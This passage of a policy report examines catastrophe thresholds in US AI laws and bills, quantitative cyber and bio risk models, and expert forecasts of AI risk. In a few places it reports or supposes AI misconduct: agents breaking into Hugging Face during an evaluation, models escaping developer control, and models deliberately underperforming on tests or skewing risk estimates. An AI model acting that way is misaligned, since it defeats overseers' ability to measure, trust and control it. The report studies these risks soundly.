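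Companies may express the required estimate in numbers, ranges or words. The Code's examples include a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a grid that pairs an "unlikely" event with a "high" impact, and a grid with percentages and amounts in euros. Two companies that both call an event "unlikely" may mean quite different odds.

The duty to estimate probability is still useful because a developer that must state one, even in words, has to consider how likely a harm is as well as how severe it would be. Regulators can then ask what evidence led the developer to choose "unlikely" rather than "likely". California's law requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks but does not expressly require them to estimate the probability of each one. Europe's approach requires estimates of both probability and severity but sets no minimum for either.

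### Where the figures came from

The American figures have a traceable history but little published reasoning behind them. An early version of SB 1047 already used $500 million, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. That version applied the figure to a model's "hazardous capability", meaning that the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. The first RAISE Act used 100 people and $1 billion. CSIS reports that California's legislators lowered the figure from 100 people to 50 in the final text of SB 53, and New York, Illinois and Massachusetts followed.

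The Assembly committee explained the three causes but not the figures. After the veto, Newsom had appointed a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Guha's co-author Cuéllar, which recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk. The committee argued that each listed cause met this test, because launching a large cyberattack or making a new pathogen had once required expert knowledge. In discussing the definition, it gave no reason for choosing 50 people or $1 billion. Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for lacking an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, but the committee offered no such analysis for the new figures.

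The pairing of lives and money also has no obvious logic. If the two limits are meant to mark equally serious events, $1 billion for 50 people values each death or serious injury at $20 million. The earlier limit of 100 people implied a value of $10 million. Legislators may never have intended such an exchange rate, but the committee's discussion does not explain why the casualty limit fell by half while the financial limit did not change.

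Companies had set much higher thresholds. In its safety framework of April 2025, OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, used figures on the same scale, and Kasirzadeh criticized it for not justifying them. An attack that killed 300 people would far exceed California's threshold for a catastrophe but fall well short of OpenAI's definition. A high threshold suits a company deciding when to apply its strictest safeguards, while a lower one makes sense for a law meant to give early warning. SB 53 now requires large developers to explain how they handle the smaller disasters as well.

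Agreement among the states is weak evidence that 50 people and $1 billion are the right limits. CSIS found that key state lawmakers coordinated their work and heard from many of the same companies, researchers and campaign groups. The yearly review in SB 53 will not necessarily improve the limits either. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but the review provision does not mention the definition of catastrophic risk.

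### Anthropic's draft bill

The California definition then reached Congress in a proposal with far greater consequences. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework that recommended a definition in line with SB 53. The company drafted a federal bill based on the framework and shared it with a few congressional offices. Politico published the confidential text on October 16.

The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the risk were foreseeable, imminent and above the 50-person or $1 billion limit, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) reports that officials would need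 to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe.

The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for a blocking order. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the independent evaluators who check companies' models. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

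"Imminent" adds a timing condition that SB 53's definition lacks, and it makes the lack of a stated probability matter more. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of killing 51 people this week, and another has a 1% chance of killing a million people sometime in the next year. The expected harm is about 46 deaths for the first and 10,000 for the second. A court could readily call the first danger imminent but might well refuse to block the second model. In California, the two lawyers' disagreement would affect what a company published, but under this draft it could keep a dangerous model in use while they argued in court.

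Critics also objected that the draft would override some state laws on frontier AI and prevent state legislatures or courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concluded that the draft arguably made a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law, though he praised its provisions on company security and automated AI research. The federal government had recently acted without relying on any casualty figure. In June 2026, according to CSIS, it used an export-control directive to block non-US citizens' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

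*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply to the criticism from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino wrote that the risk threshold came directly from California law, would not free companies from liability and would leave the government's other powers in place. He accepted that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". He defended a meaningful legal test for blocking models, since officials could abuse the power, but agreed that the test must not be so strict that nobody ever used the power. Anthropic also promised to revise the draft bill's wording on state laws.

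Mowshowitz was not satisfied with the thresholds, which he described as a compromise between people worried about AI, who want them lower, and the industry, which wants them higher. He argued that the balance had shifted since incidents such as OpenAI agents breaking into Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. A similar break-in that killed nobody and cost less than $1 billion would not reach the draft's thresholds, even though it would show that agents could escape control. Cimino had compared blocking orders with urgent action against workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz answered that an AI disaster might be irreversible, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterward.

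Supporters of a low threshold have the better argument about warning signs, because a company or regulator that waits for evidence of 50 likely casualties may learn of the danger too late. But lowering the figure to 10 would not help a court decide how probable those casualties must be. It would also cover more ordinary accidents, for which a nationwide ban on a model could be excessive. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for governments to have the power to block models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". That wording would fit the model with a 1% chance of killing a million people better than "imminent" does, but a judge would still have to decide what counts as significant.

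### Other bills in Congress

The main rival to Anthropic's draft was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which LawAI, a legal research institute, says took months to negotiate. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that the House draft, like the state laws, concentrated on catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would require outside evaluators to assess companies for such risks and, unlike Anthropic's draft, would set standards for the evaluators.

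According to Hashim, both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. If either passed, a definition chosen by Congress would therefore matter more than California's.

In September 2026, Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar and Republican Senators Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a separate AI safety bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, cites unnamed sources who considered it the only bill with a chance before 2027.

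Congress will also have to decide whether a model can be available while the evidence about its danger is unclear, which may matter more than whether the threshold is 50 or 100 casualties. Under Anthropic's draft, a model stays available unless officials persuade a court that a catastrophe is imminent. Under a licensing system, a new model would stay off the market until officials allowed it. If the evidence about the hypothetical biology model remained as unclear as it was for the two lawyers, the model would probably stay in use under Anthropic's draft, while a licensing system could prevent its release.

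## Can the expected harm from an AI model be calculated?

In the last section's example, a developer estimated the added yearly risk from its biology model at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 500, and two lawyers drew opposite conclusions. Risk modeling is a way to produce such an estimate and find out why its range is so wide. Analysts describe how an AI model could lead to harm, attach a number to each step, and combine the numbers, much as nuclear engineers do for reactors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research group SaferAI, adapts this approach to AI in six steps.

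### Attempts, success and harm

For attacks that people carry out with an AI model's help, the basic formula is:

expected harm per year = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

Murray and colleagues split the attempts into the number of attackers and how often each one tries, because AI could attract new attackers as well as speed up existing ones. AI's contribution is the marginal risk:

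AI's contribution = expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI

Suppose an attack has three stages, and attackers can get through the first by either of two routes. The numbers here are invented:

| Input | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts by each attacker per year | 5 | 5 |
| Stage 1, route A succeeds | 20% | 40% |
| Stage 1, route B succeeds | 10% | 10% |
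| Stage 2 succeeds | 50% | 60% |
| Stage 3 succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| Harm per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million |

An attacker who can try both routes fails at stage 1 only if both fail. All three stages must succeed, so their probabilities multiply. (Each one is the chance of success given that the earlier stages succeeded.) Without AI:

stage 1 = 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28

whole attack = 0.28 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.07

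expected harm = 500 attempts × 0.07 × $2 million = $70 million

With AI:

stage 1 = 1 − (0.6 × 0.9) = 0.46

whole attack = 0.46 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.138

expected harm = 600 attempts × 0.138 × $2 million ≈ $166 million

AI adds about $96 million a year to the expected harm. The expected harm rose 2.4-fold, even though no input more than doubled, because the increases multiplied. If attackers could try only one route, perhaps because a failure would alert the target, the probability for stage 1 would be that of the route they chose.

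A very difficult stage limits the harm AI can add. If stage 3 succeeded only 1% of the time, with or without AI, AI would still multiply the expected harm by 2.4 but would add less than $2 million a year. A developer that looked only at the multiplier would miss how small the added harm is. Looking only at the dollar figure, it might overlook how much more harm AI would add if it later made stage 3 easier.

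### Choosing the scenarios and the stages

Nobody can model every possible attack, so the first of the six steps is to choose representative scenarios. Murray and colleagues classify attacks by who carries them out, whom they target and what method they use. In cybersecurity this gave 560 combinations. They removed implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military systems, and prioritized attacks that were already common or that AI seemed likely to help. They acknowledge that this selection favors familiar attacks. Scenarios chosen this way would leave out the harm from an AI agent that attacked a new kind of target in a new way.

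The second step is to divide each scenario into stages. More stages make each question easier to answer and show where an attack is most likely to fail, but they also let estimation errors compound. If an attack has ten stages, each with a 90% chance of success, it succeeds 35% of the time, but an analyst who estimated 95% for every stage would get 60%. Detailed questions can also lead experts to imagine different versions of the same attack, and probabilities from different versions shouldn't be combined. The researchers therefore stop dividing once an expert can reasonably estimate each stage.

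The third step is to estimate the harm without AI, using past attack rates, incident reports and expert review. Even in cybersecurity the records are poor, because criminals rarely reveal their failures and companies often hide successful attacks. The researchers tested whether a reviewer would catch mistakes by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, along with their stated reasons. He objected to all three. This is evidence that he read the figures critically, but it does not show that the other nine were right.

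The baseline also becomes harder to measure as more attackers use AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, warns that attacks made without AI will become harder to identify. Analysts may then have to recruit people and compare their performance with and without a model.

### From a test score to a probability

The fourth step is to choose indicators, which are measurements of an AI model that give evidence about the inputs. Controlled trials with people would be more informative than benchmarks, but they are expensive and their results apply only to the model tested. Murray and colleagues therefore use benchmarks that resemble the attack in question, that other researchers accept, and that the best models have not yet mastered.

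A benchmark score does not show how often real attacks will succeed, so in the fifth step experts estimate how the two are related. Researchers might show an expert a programming task and ask how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI model would be to complete this stage of the attack if that task were the hardest the model could solve. "Could solve" means succeeding more than nine times in ten. The expert repeats the estimate for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the researchers fill in the values between them. They can then use the resulting curve to estimate the likelihood for a new AI model from its test results.

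This is a form of expert elicitation, a structured way to get estimates from specialists. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again. Few people understand both AI and the kind of attack being assessed, and one scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work.

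Capability tests are hard to interpret because they don't show how much harm a model's abilities would cause. Expert elicitation still relies on guesses about that harm, but it divides them into specific stages that other people can dispute. A critic who thinks the final figure is too high can identify the stage responsible, which is much harder when a company calls a risk "moderate" without further explanation.

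### Combining the uncertainty

The sixth step is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each input from an expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The resulting distribution can support statements such as "there is a 10% chance that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion."

The width of the distribution depends on whether the errors are related. Suppose four inputs are multiplied together, and each has a 90% range from a third of the best estimate to three times it. If the errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, some cancel out, and the 90% range for the product runs from a ninth of the central figure to nine times it. If the errors always go in the same direction, the range runs from 1/81 of the central figure to 81 times it.

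Murray and colleagues take all the inputs for each run from one expert, so a pessimist's high estimates stay together. But their method omits some connections between inputs, such as that a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers. Jackson and colleagues point out that five inputs form ten pairs that might be related and ten inputs form 45, so estimating every relationship would soon require more judgments than analysts could obtain.

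### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios and measured harm as expected economic losses per year. It rated attackers from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the most capable governments).

| Attack | Attacker level | Estimated effect of the best AI of late 2025 on expected harm |
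|---|---|---|
| Phishing (deceptive messages) | 1 | Higher, with the largest proportional rise |
| Theft of company data | 2 | Higher |
| Theft of passwords for resale | 2 | Higher |
| Overloading a company's systems | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against small companies | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against large companies | 3 | Lower |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | 4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | 4 | Higher |
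| Espionage | 5 | Lower |

The researchers used two indicators: Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. At the time, the best AI models solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The researchers estimated the total harm without AI, with models at those levels, and with a future model that could reliably solve every task. Their estimate was significantly higher for the future model than for the AI of the time.

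The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. They gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, which required about 50 sets of figures from each person. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to simulate five different experts. One human specialist then checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

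The team also ran the simulated experts on the small-company scenario to compare them with the human experts. The two groups' probability estimates differed by 6% on average and by at most 15%. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the AI estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the humans' estimate of the total increase could be more than ten times the AI's. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, so a tenfold error is quite possible in the eight scenarios without human estimates.

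The human experts also disagreed with one another, most of all about quantities and about the effects of the most capable AI. A small share of very high values pulled their average estimate of the increase above the range that contained the middle half of the results. One expert, apparently ignoring the baseline, estimated that a risk factor would be a third as large with AI as without it. Another gave the same answer for easy and hard benchmark tasks.

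The two decreases in the table are probably not real findings about AI. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI tools could get in a skilled attacker's way, which is plausible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, and that lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities, the researchers used a distribution whose average is:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

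If the damage from an attack is most likely $1 million but could be anywhere from $0.5 million to $19.5 million, the average is $4 million. If the range is only $0.5 million to $1.5 million, the average falls to $1 million. AI would therefore appear to reduce harm if an estimator used the wider range for attacks without AI but neglected the worst cases for attacks with it.

The main factor behind the increases varied across the nine scenarios. AI mainly raised the chance of success in some, and the number of attackers or the damage in others. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. The simulated experts thought that more frequent attacks would expose criminals to the police and strain their resources.

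Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and consider them more useful for comparing risks. That is sensible, but even the comparisons depend heavily on one AI model's judgment. The figures also became outdated quickly. Cybench, one of the study's two indicators, was close to saturated by July 2026, so it had nearly reached the level in the study's hypothetical future.

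### A dollar figure for one model

Anterola and colleagues used the same formula to estimate how much cybercrime a single AI model might add. They started from an estimate by Kamile Lukosiute, John Halstead and Luca Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The three had compared 27 earlier estimates and combined victim surveys with security spending figures. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled only $16.6 billion.

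Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and chose the inputs so that the total would match. For ransomware against large organizations, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million of harm per success:

50,000 × 0.5 × $4 million = $100 billion

They then assumed that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would lead to 10% more attempts, and that 60% of these would succeed:

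5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

The 60% comes from a test in which the model fully took over a simulated network in six of ten attempts, and the 10% is the researchers' assumption. The calculated extra harm from all ten kinds of attack came to $67.9 billion a year if anyone could use the model online.

This calculation leaves the success rate of existing attackers unchanged. If they used the model too and also succeeded 60% of the time, the full formula would give:

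55,000 × 0.6 × $4 million − $100 billion = $32 billion

That is more than two and a half times the original figure for the same attack and AI model, so the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about who uses the model.

The simulated network has surprisingly little influence on the total. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from mass attacks by less skilled criminals, such as phishing, for which the researchers assumed the effect of AI. The total would still be $49.9 billion for a model that never completed the simulated takeover. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the takeover success rate by multiplying the probabilities for each stage, which gives 8.4% instead of 60%. They acknowledge this sevenfold gap but don't resolve it. Using the lower figure would reduce the total only to about $52 billion.

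The way a developer releases the model matters far more. The researchers multiplied the harm by a factor for each form of release. They set this at 2 for open models, which people can copy and strip of safeguards, and at 1 for a public online service. For a service limited to vetted customers, the factor ranged from 0.001 for the least skilled attackers to 0.09 for governments, which could more easily pose as legitimate customers. The table shows the resulting extra harm per year, in billions of dollars, for three values of the worldwide baseline:

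| Form of release | $100 billion baseline | $500 billion baseline | $1 trillion baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Public online service | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Public service with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted customers only | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Used only inside the company | Less than 0.01 | Less than 0.01 | Less than 0.01 |

The choice of baseline changes the result tenfold, but the choice between public and vetted access changes it about 200-fold. No measurements support the release factors, which the researchers propose as targets for auditors. To bring the central estimate below $1 billion, a company would have to show that its safeguards cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. An auditor could test parts of that claim, for instance by checking how often people open accounts with false identities.

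Anterola and colleagues' conclusion that public release would add more than $1 billion in harm is fairly robust, but it provides little information about the chance of a catastrophe. California's law applies the $1 billion figure to a single incident, whereas they add up a year of mostly small crimes, as they acknowledge. One billion dollars is also just 0.2% of their baseline, so a public model that helped criminals even slightly would add more than that.

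Neither cyber study fully accounts for defenders. Murray and colleagues leave out new defenses and assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. Anterola and colleagues calculate that their total would fall to $30.7 billion if defenders' use of AI prevented 75% of the added harm from mass attacks. If AI helped defenders more than attackers, it could reduce harm overall.

### Why the calculation fails for biology

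Anterola and colleagues also tried to apply the method to biological weapons, measuring harm in casualties, but did not reach a figure they could defend. Criminals attempt millions of cyberattacks a year, so analysts can compare at least some of their assumptions with records. But sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that analysts have almost no record of how many people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they harm.

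Their model of a biological attack has six stages. AI helps most with the stages that depend on information, and much less with those that require materials or practical laboratory skill. Because every stage must succeed, making the information stages much easier may add little to the overall risk, as in the invented example when stage 3 had a 1% chance. But some of the difficult stages can be completed in more than one way, and an analyst who considers only one will underestimate the chance of success. Laboratory automation could also make the practical stages easier, so they may not remain the bottleneck.

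The available evidence does not show how much AI changes the chance of completing all six stages. A 2024 trial by the research organization RAND found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that people made with and without the chatbots of the time. In Anthropic's later trials of laboratory planning, participants with help from Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Its successor, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance.

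In cybersecurity, simulated networks can test an attack from beginning to end. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that covered all the stages, had been independently confirmed and was still difficult for the best models. They therefore describe a limit that regulators could use once the evidence exists. It would apply if the 90th percentile of a simulation's results showed an increase in the chance of success above a preset level, such as twofold. The increase would have to come from the difficult practical stages, because better scores on the informational stages could leave the overall risk almost unchanged.

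Other researchers have calculated conditional figures. Murray and colleagues describe work in which Righetti estimates how much a hypothetical test result would increase the chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker. One such result is a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of students able to complete a difficult laboratory task. Such estimates make the assumptions explicit, but nobody can compare the figures with a record of real attacks.

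### Measuring the pace of AI research instead

Automated AI research has no single path to harm. It could make every other risk grow faster than society's defenses. Anterola and colleagues considered a calculation of expected harm infeasible and proposed a test based on the rate of progress:

rate = (score of the new model − score of an earlier model) / time between them

They would score models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A company would cross the limit if its models improved at least five times as fast as a fixed historical trend for at least three months. The researchers took the fivefold figure from OpenAI's policy and showed that it is roughly consistent with Anthropic's, which refers to a doubling. Progress at five times the normal rate for three months adds the same extra amount as progress at twice the normal rate for a year:

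(5 − 1) × 3 months = (2 − 1) × 12 months

They tried the test on Claude Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's version of the index, the top score among the company's models rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or about 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast, which is well below the limit.

This test requires far fewer assumptions than the calculation for cybercrime, and outsiders can repeat it if companies publish their scores. But it has weaknesses as a warning. It measures progress that has already happened, so the new model could be speeding up research before anyone sees the effect. It does not show whether AI or something else, such as more computing power, caused the acceleration. The limit is also deliberately the least demanding one that the companies' policies share. A company could sustain a doubled rate of progress indefinitely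 without reaching it, even though Anthropic's policy treats a doubling as a serious change.

### Rare attacks and averages

An estimate of expected harm can be accurate on average and still miss the disasters that worry governments most. Suppose 999 attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $1 billion. The average is about $2 million, and half of the total comes from the single largest attack. An expert who pictures a typical attack would estimate $1 million, about half the true average. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates such risks, because it measures experts' uncertainty about the average harm, not how much harm varies from attack to attack. They recommend modeling the largest events separately.

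The analysts' distributions also don't show how likely a single billion-dollar attack is. A 10% chance that *expected* losses exceed $1 billion reflects their uncertainty about the average loss. Legislators who define a catastrophe as one very large incident need the probability of such an incident, which requires a different calculation.

One mistaken input can also affect every scenario. If an AI model deliberately performed badly on tests, or the testers failed to bring out its full ability, every estimate based on the scores would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of this would outweigh any other input if analysts included it, but so far they have assumed that the scores are accurate.

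### What the expert workshop left open

Jackson and colleagues list problems beyond the quality of individual estimates. Their criticism is well informed but not independent, because Murray and several other SaferAI researchers helped write the paper.

Participants in the workshop suggested that many current results are lower bounds, because any set of scenarios leaves out part of the risk. A lower bound is enough to show that a model is too dangerous, but a developer needs an upper bound to show that its model is safe. Researchers have no accepted way to tell how much of the total risk their scenarios cover, and the problem is worse for loss of control, which has no historical cases.

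Most risk models also describe a fixed attack against a fixed defense, but real attackers and defenders respond to each other, sometimes within hours. Analysts could include those responses but would have to estimate many more inputs. They could instead update simpler models often, such as when a developer releases a much more capable AI system or someone discovers a new kind of attack. Participants doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

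They did not agree on one best structure for a risk model and expected to need several. Climate scientists already combine the results of different models. If two models of AI risk produced very different totals but, in both, checking customers' identities prevented more harm than faster software updates, a company would still have good reason to start with the identity checks. Ranking safeguards may be the most useful role for risk modeling at present, because it requires less accuracy than proving that the remaining risk is below a limit.

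Opinion was divided on using AI in place of experts. AI is cheap and fast, and it can produce thousands of estimates. But a model that estimates the danger from similar models may share their blind spots, and a more capable one might have an incentive to skew its answers. Policymakers may also trust AI less than human specialists, even where it performs equally well.

Some participants wanted AI developers to build the first version of the risk models and outside evaluators to be free to challenge it. They agreed that an organization should not audit a developer it also sells services to. Developers may need legal protection before they will report a dangerous scenario they have not yet fixed, and the most detailed versions of the models may have to stay confidential because they could help attackers.

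### Checking the estimates against events

As of September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported that the field could not test its estimates of catastrophic risk against outcomes, the way insurers can compare a flood model with flood records. The catastrophes have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Researchers have mostly checked whether their methods agree with each other. In one check, Murray and colleagues found that simulated experts' estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points depending on which of two benchmarks they used. This is evidence that the estimates are reliable, but consistent estimates can still be wrong.

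Parts of a risk model are easier to test than the whole. Researchers could publish a prediction of how much an AI model will help beginners with one stage of an attack, then run a controlled trial. If the result didn't match the prediction, they would know which input to correct without waiting for a disaster.

Data on real crime could provide another test. One of the SaferAI models predicts a substantial rise in a common type of ransomware attack, measured per criminal group, once AI can solve every BountyBench task. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice. If it did not appear, they would have to reconsider their inputs, although better defenses could also explain its absence. A rise would give analysts more reason to trust the method for common cybercrimes, but would not show whether it works for attacks that have never happened.

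## Can expert forecasts supply the missing probabilities?

Risk modelers ask specialists about one stage of an attack at a time. A more direct approach is to ask people how likely the catastrophe itself is. People who work on AI call such an estimate a "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". Researchers have collected thousands of these estimates, which differ enormously.

### The 2022 tournament

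The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) describes a tournament the institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 "superforecasters", generalists with unusually accurate records on short-term questions. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and the organizers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

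The organizers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for long-range questions they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. This encourages effort, but it does not reward accuracy about the events themselves.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. These were the median (middle) estimates of the risk from AI by 2100:

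| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Opinions also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Even among the superforecasters, a quarter put it at 1% or more, while the lowest quarter gave estimates too close to zero to see on the published chart. Across all participants, excluding seven who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

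*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. It suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed. People most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, when they could soon be proved wrong. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

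The institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Many of their disagreements came from differences in worldview that had little to do with AI. A regulator could combine everyone's answers into one figure, but that figure would depend heavily on how many people the organizers had invited from each side.

### Surveys of AI researchers

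Surveys reach far more people but give them less time to think. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covered 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. One question asked them to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Others asked directly about extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

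The wording of the question affected the answers. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in the journal version of the results that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The median estimate was 5% for future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment, but 10% when the question specified that humans would be unable to control the AI. Losing control is only one way that AI could cause such an outcome, so the narrower outcome should be no more likely than the broader one. Different researchers answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but a measure that doubles when the question becomes narrower is not very reliable.

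Only about 15% of invitees took part, and those worried about AI may have been more willing to reply. Katja Grace, who has led the survey four times, defends its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) and attributes some of the criticism to an overly brief description of an earlier survey.

Newer estimates from people who work on AI safety are higher. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) reports that in September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The summit attendees are informed but far from a random sample, since few people would go to such a meeting if they thought the risk negligible.

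The forecasts also cover different time periods. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over a decade would be about 1 in 95 a year, and the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 would be about 1 in 20,000 a year, roughly 200 times lower.

None of these figures supplies the probability missing from American AI laws. Killing 10% of humanity means about 800 million deaths, but California's definition of a catastrophe starts at 51 deaths or serious injuries. A forecaster could reasonably think extinction is almost impossible and a disaster that meets California's definition is quite likely.

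### A narrower question about epidemics

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the institute's next major study of AI risk, concerned an event closer to what regulators might try to prevent. Researchers asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the probability that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000.

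The median specialist put the baseline at 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Taken at face value, the medians imply at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year:

(1.5% − 0.3%) × 100,000 = 1,200

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* included scenarios in which AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus. The specialists who took part expected two measures together to bring the risk back close to the baseline: keeping the best models closed and protected against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. This is more useful to a policymaker than a p(doom) because it connects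 a change in the estimate to particular measures.

Most of the study's participants did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030, but according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* (2025), later testing indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already done so. By the specialists' own figures, the risk had therefore risen fivefold. They might not have accepted that conclusion, because an expert who sees a model pass a test years early may decide either that AI is more dangerous than expected or that the test was a poor guide to danger.

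### The case against using these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on such forecasts. They accept that forecasters can assign probabilities to unique events. But they argue that officials who restrict people's freedom owe them a justification, and that nobody can justify these particular numbers. They consider three ways a forecaster might persuade a skeptic.

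A forecaster could estimate the risk from similar past cases, called a reference class. Car insurers do this when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps to estimate whether people will build AI far more capable than humans or lose control of it. Deaths that AI has already caused are not much better evidence. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend based on those deaths would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe today's technology rather than the systems people fear.

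Another way is to calculate the probability from an accepted theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency falls with size. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact it would take to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI risk depends on future inventions and on how governments and companies behave, and no comparable theory exists for either.

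Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that accurate past predictions are not enough reason to trust a forecaster's estimates of AI risk. They say that success at predicting elections would not make someone credible about an alien landing, and that even a long record would be little evidence of whether a forecaster overestimates very rare events.

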